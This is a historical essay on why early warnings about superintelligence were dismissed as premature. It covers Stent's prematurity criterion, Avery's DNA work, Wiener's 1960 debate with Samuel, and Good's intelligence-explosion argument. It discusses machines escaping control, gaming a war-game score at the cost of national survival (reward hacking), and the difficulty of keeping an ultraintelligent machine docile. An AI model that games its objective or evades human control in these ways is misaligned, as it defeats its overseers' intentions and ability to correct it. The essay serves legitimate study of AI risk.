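# Why early warnings about advanced AI risk were dismissed as premature

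## What it means for a discovery or a warning to be premature

Since the mid-twentieth century, a few mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have warned that machines more capable than people might escape human control. For most of that time, most artificial intelligence (AI) researchers ignored or rejected the warnings, often saying they came too early. Whether that was reasonable depends partly on what "too early" means. Historians and sociologists of science have studied a closely related question since the 1960s, which is why scientists sometimes do nothing with a claim that later proves correct.

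The warnings concern superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Some rest on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines become good enough at designing machines that each generation could build a better one, and machine ability could grow very fast. The fear is that people will build a superintelligence before they know how to align it, which means making it pursue what its makers or users intend. That forecast has neither come true nor failed, whereas historians mostly study cases whose outcomes are known.

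### Stent's criterion and the discovery that genes are DNA

In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent asked whether calling a discovery "ahead of its time" explains anything. If a discovery counts as premature only because nobody used it, its prematurity cannot explain why nobody used it. Stent proposed a test that does not depend on whether anyone used the discovery. Under this test, a discovery is premature if scientists cannot connect its implications, by a series of simple logical steps, to canonical knowledge, meaning what their field generally accepts at the time.

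His main example was a 1944 paper by Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty of the Rockefeller Institute in New York. *Knowledge and Prematurity* (Wyatt, 1975) describes the accident in the 1920s that led to their work. The bacteriologist Frederick Griffith was studying pneumococci, the bacteria that cause pneumonia. The dangerous form has a smooth outer capsule of sugars, which a harmless mutant form lacks. Griffith injected mice with live harmless bacteria and heat-killed dangerous ones to see whether capsule material from the dead cells would start the live cells making capsules again. Some did, but their capsules were of the dead strain's type. Something had passed from the dead cells to the living ones and changed their inherited traits.

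Avery's group spent more than a decade identifying the substance that could turn one type of pneumococcus into another. By 1944 they had a highly purified extract from Type III pneumococci. When they added tiny amounts of it to bacteria without capsules, derived from Type II, some became Type III bacteria with full capsules and passed the change on to their descendants. Chemical, enzymatic and immunological tests detected no protein, free fat or active sugar in the extract. According to the summary of the group's paper, reprinted in Wyatt (1972), *When does Information become Knowledge?*, the extract consisted "principally, if not solely" of DNA.

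If DNA by itself transmits a heritable trait, it must differ from one gene to another, since otherwise it could not specify one trait rather than another. In 1944 biochemists had grounds for thinking that it did not differ. Until well into the 1930s they took DNA for a small molecule containing one each of four chemical units, the nucleotides. Later measurements showed that the molecule is huge, but most biochemists still assumed that the four units simply repeat in the same order, which would make DNA as monotonous as starch or cellulose. Proteins vary enormously, so biologists had assigned the genes to protein. No chain of steps connected Avery's result to accepted knowledge, because nobody could say how a uniform molecule might carry information. Avery and his colleagues recognized this gap. They wrote that if their results held up, nucleic acids must have a biological specificity "the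 chemical basis of which is as yet undetermined".

Stent's evidence that geneticists could do little with the finding comes largely from a 1950 symposium for the fiftieth anniversary of genetics. Of the twenty essayists who surveyed the field, only Alfred Mirsky, Avery's colleague at the Rockefeller Institute, gave Avery more than a passing mention, and he doubted that the extract was pure DNA. Hermann Muller, then the leading theorist of the gene, mentioned neither Avery nor DNA in his essay on the nature of the gene. Stent, who in 1948 had joined a group studying bacterial viruses at the California Institute of Technology, acknowledged that he too had failed to see what followed from Avery's paper.

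Two findings supplied the missing connection. By 1950 the biochemist Erwin Chargaff had shown that the four nucleotides do not occur in equal amounts and that their proportions differ between species, so DNA might not be monotonous after all. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase showed that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80 percent of the viral DNA enters and at least 80 percent of the viral protein stays outside. Biologists could now easily suppose that the order of the nucleotides carries the information. Within months they were speculating about a genetic code, and James Watson and Francis Crick published the double helix in 1953.

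The 1952 experiment was in some respects weaker than Avery's, which may be the best argument for Stent's criterion. Wyatt points out that about a fifth of the viral protein could not be removed from the infected bacteria and that the method detected only proteins containing sulphur. Critics had repeatedly objected that protein might have contaminated Avery's samples, but hardly anyone raised this objection against Hershey and Chase. The strength of the new experiment therefore cannot be the whole reason biologists accepted in 1952 what they had hesitated over in 1944. Much of the reason must be that Chargaff had changed the chemical understanding of DNA that the result had to fit.

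### Did geneticists overlook Avery?

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg thought Stent had the history wrong. Some time after December 1972 he sent *Scientific American* a rebuttal, *Reply to Gunther Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity' of the Work of Avery*, which the magazine did not publish. In *The Transformation of Genetics by DNA* (1994), written for the fiftieth anniversary of the discovery, he counted almost 300 citations of the 1944 paper in its first decade and recalled lively argument about it in New York, where he was an undergraduate when it came out. Biologists had at least seven rival interpretations of the result, including that the extract contained a virus, a chemical that provoked one particular mutation, or a fragment of the bacterium's own genetic material.

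Mirsky's objection was also serious. Even a trace of protein too small to detect contains a vast number of molecules, and biochemists remembered earlier mistakes of this kind, such as the 1935 announcement that a crystallised plant virus was pure protein. Lederberg sympathised with Mirsky at the time. He did not think so important a claim should be accepted on first hearing, and in his view the dispute was useful because it led people to do experiments. Chargaff took up the composition of DNA, Lederberg began his own work on genes in bacteria, and McCarty and Rollin Hotchkiss devised better ways to exclude protein.

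The reception also varied by field. In his 2021 essay *Scientific Dissent*, Ernest Hook describes microbiologists who quickly repeated the transformation in other bacteria and protein chemists who argued for contamination. Most geneticists worked on higher organisms and had no training in biochemistry, so they could not judge the chemists' objection. Those who knew of the finding at all mostly neither accepted nor rejected it, because they could do little with it.

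Stent and his critics disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Stent had said explicitly that Avery's work was noticed and considered important, but he argued that geneticists could not build on it. That still holds for geneticists in general, though not for Chargaff and Lederberg, who built on it at once. A claim can evidently be useless to most of a profession and very fruitful for a few people in it. In this case, one of those few produced the evidence that made the claim useful to everybody else.

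Wyatt adds some practical obstacles. The paper appeared in a medical journal, and British libraries held thirty-six copies of it, more than half in medical or veterinary collections. Neither the paper's title nor its summary contains the word "gene", and a reader who searched the abstracting journals under "heredity" or "mutation" would not have found it. These obstacles are only part of the explanation, because news of the result also spread by word of mouth. Salvador Luria, a leader of the group working on bacterial viruses, knew of the result before it was published but did little with it, partly because his own theory required genetic material with very little DNA.

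In his later paper, Wyatt proposed a second, technical kind of prematurity, in which scientists lack the means to take a finding further by experiment. Penicillin was premature in both ways. Physicians were not receptive to the idea of an antibiotic until the sulphonamide drugs had made it familiar, and Alexander Fleming persisted but could not purify his crude samples. The distinction is useful for any claim about machines that do not yet exist, because people may find the claim hard to believe, or may believe it but have nothing to experiment on.

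### Why scientists turn down new claims

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi defended the rejection of implausible claims, even though his own theory had been rejected that way. Between 1914 and 1916 he published a theory of adsorption, the process by which gas molecules stick to a solid surface. He assumed that the force on a molecule depends only on its position, whether or not other molecules are nearby. He had strong experimental support, but physicists had just discovered how much of the structure of matter depends on electrical forces. They concluded that adsorption must be electrical too, which ruled out Polanyi's assumption. Stent reports that the leading authorities thought the theory ridiculous. Polanyi believed that defending it would have ended his career if he had not also published more acceptable work on other subjects. In the 1930s a quantum-mechanical account of the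 forces between molecules made his assumption conceivable, but by then his theory had such a bad reputation that chemists did not rediscover it until the 1950s.

Half a century after the event, Polanyi wrote that this miscarriage "could not have been avoided". He argued that scientists working on common problems need a shared view of how nature behaves, and have to presume that evidence against it is mistaken. They should set such evidence aside even when they cannot explain it, in the hope that it will turn out to be false or irrelevant. Hook quotes his practical argument that journals receive a constant stream of work from "cranks, frauds and bunglers", and that editors who want to keep it out must often refuse a paper simply because its conclusions look unsound given current knowledge. Polanyi accepted that they would sometimes refuse a good one.

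Hook largely agrees, and his strongest example shows the harm that can follow when people outside a field act on a view the field has rejected. The molecular biologist Peter Duesberg denied that HIV causes AIDS. South Africa's government followed his advice and held back on prevention and treatment. Hook, citing research on the policy, attributes more than 300,000 avoidable deaths to it. He has also found that scientists often test even fairly wild claims. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic tested Linus Pauling's belief that large doses of vitamin C could cure cancer and found no benefit, and many laboratories tried to reproduce cold fusion. Hook advises anyone with a premature claim to find the steps that connect it to what the field already accepts.

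That is good advice for an individual, but it shows a problem with Polanyi's defence. Somebody has to look for the connecting steps before the claim is plausible, as Chargaff did. A community in which everyone strictly obeyed the presumption would never correct its mistakes, so the defence works only if most people obey it and a few do not. Stent's version, that a community may properly ignore premature claims, has the same weakness. *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a 2002 volume edited by Hook, collects responses to Stent from scientists, historians and philosophers, who did not reach agreement.

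Implausibility is only one reason why scientists resist discoveries. The American sociologist Bernard Barber made the subject respectable in 1961 with his paper "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery". The historian I. Bernard Cohen remarked, in a review printed in *Science Historian I.B. Cohen Reviews Social Studies of Science* (Garfield, 1992), that people who imagine scientists welcoming every novelty tend to avoid the topic. *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) summarises Barber's sources of resistance as conflict with the science of the day, professional specialisation and the discoverer's standing among other scientists. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, writing with Lederberg, also lists publication in an obscure place and conflict with religious or political doctrine.

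The cases above illustrate most of these. The science of the day was an obstacle for both Polanyi and Avery, and specialisation also hindered Avery. Gregor Mendel is the usual example of low standing. He was a monk in an out-of-the-way monastery, and his work on heredity in peas lay unused for thirty-five years after 1865. Stent thought low standing was the wrong explanation. Biologists in 1865 knew of nothing in the cell that could correspond to Mendel's discrete hereditary units, and his statistics were unfamiliar to them. By 1900 they had seen chromosomes divide and had grown used to statistics.

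Conflict with accepted science is a reason to doubt a claim, and a careful person may be right to act on that doubt. The author's obscurity, or where a library shelved the journal, is very little evidence of whether the claim is true. Judging whether a profession was reasonable to reject a claim therefore requires knowing what its members actually objected to, and whether they would have raised the same objection to a famous colleague.

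### Discoveries that came late

Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, describe the opposite case, a "postmature" discovery, which scientists looking back are surprised nobody made sooner. To qualify, the discovery must also have been one that scientists could have made earlier with the methods then available, understood, and appreciated the implications of.

Their example is Lederberg's own discovery, made with Edward Tatum in 1946, that bacteria exchange genes in a form of sex. Researchers could in principle have looked for this by 1908, when one of them was already using drug resistance to tell bacterial strains apart, but hardly anyone did. In 1875 the botanist Ferdinand Cohn had classified all bacteria as "fission fungi", organisms that reproduce only by splitting, and everyone who used the name repeated the assumption. Bacteriologists who used Robert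 Koch's methods for growing pure cultures then learned to attribute any sign of variation to contamination, and experiments on variation got a reputation for being error-prone and slightly disreputable. Medical bacteriologists studied diseases and geneticists studied larger organisms, so neither field considered the question its responsibility.

The two people who did take it up could risk failure. Lederberg was a medical student and did not need a publishable thesis. Tatum had a well-established laboratory with several other projects running, so he could spend a little time on one that was unlikely to succeed. Zuckerman and Lederberg suggest that high-risk problems generally fall to people who are either marginal, like Lederberg, or secure, like Tatum.

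For the AI warnings, we can ask whether anyone in 1960 or 1990 could have connected the danger to accepted knowledge or done useful work on it, which is a sharper question than whether the critics were wrong. If nobody could, the long neglect did little harm and hardly anyone is to blame. If people had the methods and concepts but did not regard the danger as a problem, research on it came later than it needed to. The answer may well differ from decade to decade.

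### How a warning differs from a discovery

Calling Avery's result a premature discovery assumes that Avery was right. Zuckerman and Lederberg therefore say that people can recognise prematurity only in retrospect. Stent wanted to apply the idea to the present as well. Around 1960 some psychologists reported transferring a memory by training one animal and then giving an extract of its tissue to another, by injection or as food. Other researchers had trouble repeating the experiments, and Stent acknowledged that the results might be false. He still called the theory premature, "whether true or false", because no chain of reasonable inferences led from what neurophysiologists knew about the brain to the idea that single molecules store memories. Hook's rewording of the criterion makes this use explicit by referring to a claim or hypothesis where Stent had written "discovery".

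In that sense, one can ask whether the AI warnings were premature without first deciding whether they were correct, because a premature claim may be false. Memory transfer and the genetic role of DNA both met Stent's criterion, but only the claim about DNA was true. The famous cases also do not show that a neglected claim is probably true. Glänzel and Garfield call delayed recognition, in which a paper gets hardly any citations for years and then a great many, "the exception to the rule".

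A warning differs from all these cases because it is a conditional forecast. Avery reported something that was already true, whereas a person who gives a warning says that harm will follow if people go on as they are. If people heed an accurate warning and change course, it can end up looking just like a mistaken one. For example, if an engineer warns that heavy lorries will bring down a bridge and the town bans lorries, the bridge stands, and nobody can tell by looking at it whether the engineer was right.

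Delay also has different consequences for a discovery and a warning. Geneticists could make little of Avery's paper for eight years, and the main loss was time. When a danger is real and approaching, the same delay uses up the time people have to prepare. The most convincing evidence may be the harm itself, so anyone who holds out for the kind of proof Hershey and Chase supplied could be waiting until the accident happens. Unlike someone proposing a theory of adsorption, people who give warnings therefore ask for action before there is proof.

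Plausibility alone cannot settle the matter, because the size of the possible loss also counts. Let p be the probability of a disaster, L the loss it would cause, and r the share of the risk that some precaution would remove. On the simplest reckoning, the precaution is worth its cost C when p × r × L is greater than C. A one-in-a-hundred chance of fire may therefore be an excellent reason to install a smoke alarm, even though the same chance of a claim being true is a poor reason to rewrite a textbook. Polanyi's argument still applies, though, because people can describe endless disasters. If a large enough L excuses any p, however small and badly supported, alarms will overwhelm a community just as bad papers would overwhelm its journals.

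The arithmetic also shows that "premature" is used for two different complaints. In Stent's sense, a warning is premature if nobody can reach a credible value of p by steps that the field accepts. In the everyday sense, worry or work is premature if it comes too long before the danger to be useful. This second complaint is about r. The danger may be real, but nothing people do this year will reduce it, because they do not yet know what kind of machine they will have to make safe. The complaints are independent, so new evidence could answer one and not the other. One researcher might find superintelligence plausible but think it is two centuries away, while another might think that machines are improving fast but see no sound argument that they would escape control.

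People also responded to the warnings in different ways. Some neglected them, as biologists neglected Mendel, and so left no argument to assess. Others rejected them with reasons, as Mirsky did with Avery, and those reasons can be judged against the evidence available at the time. A third group postponed the matter, granting that the danger might be real but holding that somebody should deal with it later. That position commits them to some view about when "later" begins and how they would recognize it. The same critic could both reject and postpone, by saying that machines would never get out of control and that there would be plenty of time to act if they did.

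## Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel, 1960

In May 1960 the journal *Science* printed a warning about learning machines by Norbert Wiener, one of the best-known mathematicians in the United States. Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In September *Science* printed a refutation by Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had written the program that Wiener relied on for much of his case.

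Wiener had been uneasy about machines for more than a decade. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) traces his critical view of technology to the atomic bomb. In 1949 he drafted an essay for *The New York Times*, which never ran it. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of technology, quotes the draft, in which he predicted that machines would do what people ask of them and not what people ought to have asked.

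### Wiener's argument

Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) grew out of a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959. He began by entirely rejecting the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people inferred from this belief that a machine must always remain under its maker's control, so they laughed at the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who had predicted that machines would take over from mankind.

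His counterexample was a program that played checkers. A simple program of this kind gives every legal move a score, such as

score = a × (pieces) + b × (mobility) + c × (command of the board),

and plays the move that scores highest. If the weights a, b and c never change, an opponent who finds a trick that works can use it forever. A learning program also keeps a record of its games. Between games it changes the weights so that positions common in its wins score higher and positions common in its losses score lower. The programmer chooses the factors, but the weights come out of the play.

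After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, such a program could beat its programmer. He concluded that these machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. He allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might do so only after it had finished its task, too late to prevent any harm.

Speed makes a machine harder to stop in time. Wiener wrote that by the time a driver has seen the danger and reacted, the car may already have hit the wall. To stop a machine, people need both a switch and the knowledge that something is going wrong. He compared people who have the switch but lack that knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand up because they get no signals about where their limbs are.

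The last part of the argument concerns what people tell the machine to do. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner might go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles nobody would buy, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener's more serious example was nuclear war. Nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. Programmers would have to use a war game whose rules define victory. If those rules differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including the nation's survival. (Researchers now call the general pattern reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture.) Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine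 once it has started, they must make certain beforehand that its goal is the one they actually want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener also made a different argument in the paper, which caused trouble later. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence is incompatible with complete obedience. He reasoned that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. He thought the catastrophe Butler foresaw would come "nearer and nearer" as machines improved.

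### Samuel's refutation

Samuel was an awkward opponent for Wiener because he had written the program they disagreed about. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, he took a master's degree at MIT in 1926 and is best known for his checkers program. He had described it in an IBM journal in July 1959, a few months before Wiener's lecture. Wiener had said that the program showed originality, and Samuel replied that it showed none. Few readers of *Science* could have judged the question for themselves, and they had good reason to trust Samuel. His argument is not wrong merely because his employer sold computers and had an interest in calming the public.

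Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that the intentions a machine seems to show are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions", which the machine derives from them by following the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who disagreed would have to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

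Versions of this argument are much older than computers. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* quotes Ada Lovelace, who in 1842 warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could do. It also quotes the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1887 that every reasoning machine is "destitute of all originality". Alan Turing had answered them in 1950 by suggesting that people could program a computer to produce results they could not predict. Samuel's program did more or less that, so it is odd that he took Lovelace's side.

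### Does the refutation answer the warning?

"Nothing comes out which has not been put in" could mean that a program and its inputs together determine everything the machine does, which is true and which Wiener did not need to deny. It could also mean that the programmer knows what the machine will do. That is false, because a person can write down rules without knowing what follows from them. The rules of checkers, for example, determine which move is best in every position, yet in 1960 nobody had worked those moves out.

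In *God and Golem, Inc*, his 1964 book on cybernetics and religion, Wiener drew this distinction without mentioning Samuel's reply. He wrote that the designer had "in one sense" built in the machine's unexpected intelligence, but need not have foreseen all its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, he should have been able to beat his own program easily, but for a considerable period it beat him fairly consistently.

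Samuel's point about will does not rebut the examples of the bottle factory and the war game. The factory has no will, and it ruins its owner by following his instructions exactly. In the war game, the programmer's one intention is to win on points, from which the machine may derive the "subsidiary intention" of sacrificing the country's cities. Samuel's account of where a machine's purposes come from is therefore close to Wiener's. Wiener's complaint was that people state their purposes badly, which Samuel did not discuss, at least in the passage quoted.

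Wiener had already denied in 1952 that machines have a will. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on one of Wiener's early papers and quoted him as saying that the danger of machines was not an independent will but "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel took this as a sign of how complacent Wiener had been. The remark can just as well be read as a short statement of the argument about badly stated goals.

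Samuel's choice between believing in magic and denying human will would not have worried Wiener much either. The historian Sungook Hong explains in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004) that cybernetics treated a person's intentional movements and a torpedo following its target as essentially the same, since feedback could explain both. A cybernetician might readily have accepted that people are mechanical too.

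The refutation is much stronger against the passage about slaves. A Greek slave could dominate his master because he had wants of his own, and Wiener gave no reason why a better checkers program would acquire any. Some of his illustrations also blurred the difference between having wants and being given a badly stated goal. The enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which nearly drowns the boy because he cannot make it stop fetching water, is a good example of a badly stated goal. But the genie in the *Arabian Nights* who has vowed to kill whoever frees him has wants of his own, and Samuel was right to say that a machine is not a genie.

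Wiener also claimed too much for the checkers program. Samuel lost games to it and could not predict its moves, but he still controlled it, because he could stop it whenever he liked. Wiener himself added in 1964 that Samuel had been no expert at checkers, and that with a little more instruction and practice he learned to beat his program again.

### Scale and timing

Wiener's argument from checkers to war relied on one similarity. Nobody has a complete theory of checkers, war or business, so a player must learn each from experience. He did not show that a method that worked on a board of 64 squares would work on anything so much larger, and his later remarks suggest reasons to doubt it. He wrote in *God and Golem* that a learning machine needs an objective test of success, and that without one the task is like the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the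 rules. He saw no prospect of rules good enough to define a correct translation between languages.

He also lowered his assessment of what machines could already do. In 1960 he credited them with "a fair amateur game" of chess. By 1964 he called them "comparatively poor things" that seldom reached the level of a competent amateur. He estimated that the smallest transistor then available took up about a million times as much space as a neuron, so a computer with powers comparable to the brain's would fill a fair-sized office building, if not a skyscraper.

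The only dated forecast in Wiener's 1960 paper is second-hand. Friends of his expected machines to play master chess within 10 to 25 years, and he declined to make a prediction of his own. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report, a reporter asked him whether machines might learn more than man. He answered "certainly not for a long time, if ever". He also said that talk of thinking robots taking over the earth was science fiction, unless people decided to leave everything to the machines. These answers are hard to reconcile with the claim that Butler's catastrophe was coming nearer and nearer.

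None of this weakens the war-game example very much, because it does not require a machine cleverer than people. Wiener had said in 1960 that machines may outdo people at particular tasks without exceeding their intelligence. Even a rather stupid machine would be dangerous if it acted quickly and somebody had connected it to missiles. The example does assume that somebody would connect it, and Wiener had poor evidence for that. In 1960 he thought it "quite in the cards" that learning machines would be used to program the pushing of the button. In *God and Golem* he wrote that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States or Russia was toying with the idea. Military secrecy made better evidence hard to get, but a sceptic could reasonably have asked for some.

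### How far Stent's criterion fits

Few researchers took up Wiener's warning, and the social obstacles Barber listed, such as a discoverer's low standing, do not explain why. Wiener received the National Medal of Science, published in a journal that scientists in every field read, and based his argument on a working program. If his warning was premature in Stent's sense, there must have been a gap between what computer scientists accepted and what he concluded.

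Part of Wiener's warning followed almost directly from what was already accepted in 1960. Samuel's program had shown that a machine can arrive at a way of playing that its author did not foresee. Nobody disputed that computers calculate faster than people. It is also nearly true by definition that a machine built to maximise a score will do so even where the score departs from its owner's wishes. Anyone who accepted all this had reason to agree that people should not give a learning machine sole charge of something fast and irreversible. The claim that machines might come to dominate mankind does meet Stent's criterion for prematurity, because no program of 1960 could do anything outside a narrow task and nobody could describe how one would come to resist its owner.

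Wyatt's technical kind of prematurity, in which scientists have no means of taking a claim further by experiment, fits less well. Samuel's program contained a mild case of the problem. Wiener noted that it was clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent, and he blamed its use of the same strategy throughout the game. A way of scoring positions that works well while the board is full is less relevant when few pieces remain and the player has to close in, so the score had partly stopped tracking the goal. Someone with access to a computer could have trained checkers programs on deliberately faulty scores to see how far the score and the goal can diverge and how soon an observer would notice. Such a study, whenever it came, might qualify as postmature by Zuckerman and Lederberg's standard.

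Most programmers of the time would probably have seen little point in Wiener's warning. They would have treated a faulty score as a bug that they could find by watching the program lose and correct before the next game. Wiener was worried about tasks that allow no second attempt, and experiments on checkers could not have shown how many such tasks people would one day hand to machines.

Whether a warning comes too early to be useful also depends on the danger. Wiener had practical advice about near-term dangers. In *God and Golem* he wanted a human expert to judge the output of translating machines, and he warned that a medical machine that made diagnoses without a doctor would sooner or later cause many deaths. He would have hated to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car without a way to take over the steering. He told U.S. News & World Report that armies needed systems to predict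 what would happen if they pushed the button and, above all, to show when not to push it. People could have followed all of this advice in 1964 with little difficulty. He had much less to offer against dangers nobody had yet recognised. He wrote that "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, work only for dangers that engineers already understand, and that a remote threat of human extinction would not be obvious.

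### How the press and other researchers responded

On 11 January 1960, two weeks after Wiener's lecture, *Time* covered it under the headline "Revolt of the Machines" (recorded in a bibliography in *Norbert Wiener*). The headline emphasised rebellion, the weaker part of his case and the part Samuel could answer. According to Pessimists Archive, newspapers presented Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler.

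The theme stayed popular. In spring 1961 *Life* ran a long feature called "The Machines Are Taking Over", which, according to Rough Type's *The machines are taking over*, was mostly about computers replacing factory workers, engineers and middle managers. The same year Felicia Lamport published a comic poem, which Hong reprints, in which scientists fear that thinking machines will "make mincemeat of Wieners". Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), in *Fortune*, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster.

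Hong regards Wiener's essay as the symbolic start of a new way of thinking about people and machines in the 1960s, and he reports that *God and Golem* was widely read and reviewed. Some of the critics he describes feared that automation would destroy jobs, and others, such as the historian Lewis Mumford, feared that large technical and bureaucratic systems would crush human freedom. Wiener also worried about unemployment. But none of these concerns was about how to state a goal to a machine that will take it literally.

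Computing researchers were mostly unworried, to judge by the few whose reactions are on record. Samuel opened the abstract of a 1962 article by writing that AI "is neither a myth nor a threat to man" (Samuel 1962, in *Artificial Intelligence*). Robert Fano, who ran a large computing project at MIT, told U.S. News & World Report that people could no more stop computers than stop a river, and should instead build dams to control the flow. He also compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous only in irresponsible hands. That comparison leaves out Wiener's worry that a machine could work out for itself how to reach a goal its owner had described badly.

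Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, titled one section of his draft *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* "Norbert Wiener Exaggerates". The section is in a chapter on whether the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had misled people about progress in the field, so Papert was probably objecting to Wiener's claims about what machines could do rather than to his fears.

Samuel wrote in his 1981 comments that Wiener, who had died in 1964, had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears had turned out "largely unjustified". Computers had done a great deal of good by 1981, but Wiener's war-game warning applied only if governments let learning machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Unless some government had secretly done so, the good record of computers in other work could not show whether the warning was right.

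*Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a text on the ethics of AI in education, described Wiener's advice about the purpose put into the machine as "to date largely disregarded", and added that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had recently returned to Wiener's observations. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which uses the theory of computation to argue that nobody could guarantee control of a superintelligent machine, ends by quoting Wiener on the literal-mindedness of learning machines. Both works quote him on machines that do what they are told, a part of his argument that Samuel did not refute.

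## Turing, Good and four decades of neglect, 1951–1993

Nine years before Wiener's paper, Alan Turing told British radio listeners to expect machines to take control one day. He gave the talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), on *The '51 Society*, a BBC programme on which a panel discussed each week's talk. Turing thought that once machines had begun to think, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, 2012) quotes the passage in a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk. Michael Polanyi, a regular panellist on the programme, later defended scientists' habit of setting implausible claims aside.

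Turing also gave a talk on the BBC's highbrow Third Programme that May, in a series by five British computing pioneers. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, puts the usual audience for a Third Programme broadcast at around 90,000. Listeners heard repeated assurances that computers were not turning into "electronic brains". The physicist Douglas Hartree told them that a machine carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Turing disagreed, arguing that people who give a machine orders need not know what the consequences will be. Jones found only one review of Turing's talk, by a critic who disliked the idea of a thinking machine because he thought it misused the word "think". That objection has no bearing on whether a machine could out-plan people.

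### Good's argument

Turing had not explained in any detail why machines would pull ahead so quickly. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with him on secret wartime codebreaking, supplied a mechanism. He published a first version in 1959 and the best-known one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). It has four steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
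2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

The second step is hard to deny. The third nearly follows from the first two, but teams of engineers design computers, and a machine that beats any one man might not beat a whole industry. Good had defended the first step in 1962, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of them were spent in human form. Good inferred that most of the difficulty lies in reaching the intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more than one with a lizard's, but one with a baby Newton's would cost only slightly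 more than one with an ordinary baby's. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is easily left out when he is quoted. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, for example, ends the sentence before it. The condition is also close to circular, because a machine that can be trusted to explain honestly how to control it is already largely under control, and advice from any other machine would be worthless. Good did not explain how to make the first machine docile.

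Good's 1965 paper was hardly a warning. It opens by saying that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His warnings appear in less famous texts. In 1959, the year of Wiener's Chicago lecture, he wrote that the intelligence explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Giving machines such an aim is now called the alignment problem.

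### How fast would the cycles have to be?

Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his four steps do not say how long each round of design takes. Suppose the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time in years is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4,

so every cycle, however many there are, finishes within four years. In general, if the first cycle takes T years and each later one takes a fraction q of the time of its predecessor, the total is T / (1 − q), as long as q is less than 1. If every cycle takes two years, q equals 1 and there is no such limit.

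| Length of each cycle | Time to finish five cycles | Time by which all cycles finish |
|---|---|---|
| Half the previous one | 3.9 years | 4 years |
| Same as the previous one | 10 years | No limit |
| One and a half times the previous one | 26.4 years | No limit |

In the middle row, the machine's ability could still grow dramatically. If it doubled with each two-year cycle, it would rise 32-fold in ten years and about a thousandfold in twenty. But people would have two years to examine each generation before the next arrived, so they would face a very different problem from the one in the top row.

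The size of each improvement also matters. Suppose each cycle takes half as long as the one before but also brings half the percentage gain, so the first raises ability by 100 percent, the next by 50 percent, then 25 and so on. All the cycles finish in four years, but ability grows less than fivefold. In practice the cycles could not keep getting shorter forever, because building and testing hardware takes some minimum time.

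Good therefore also had to assume that design cycles get shorter and that gains do not shrink too quickly. A better designer should work faster, but the easy improvements may run out first. Good could not test this assumption in 1965, because no machine was designing its successor. Researchers could begin to measure anything like it only once AI systems were doing part of AI research. Much later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of taking the danger seriously, recast Good's argument as a question about how fast intelligence grows when it is used to make more intelligence, and called it an open problem.

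### Why the optimists did not worry

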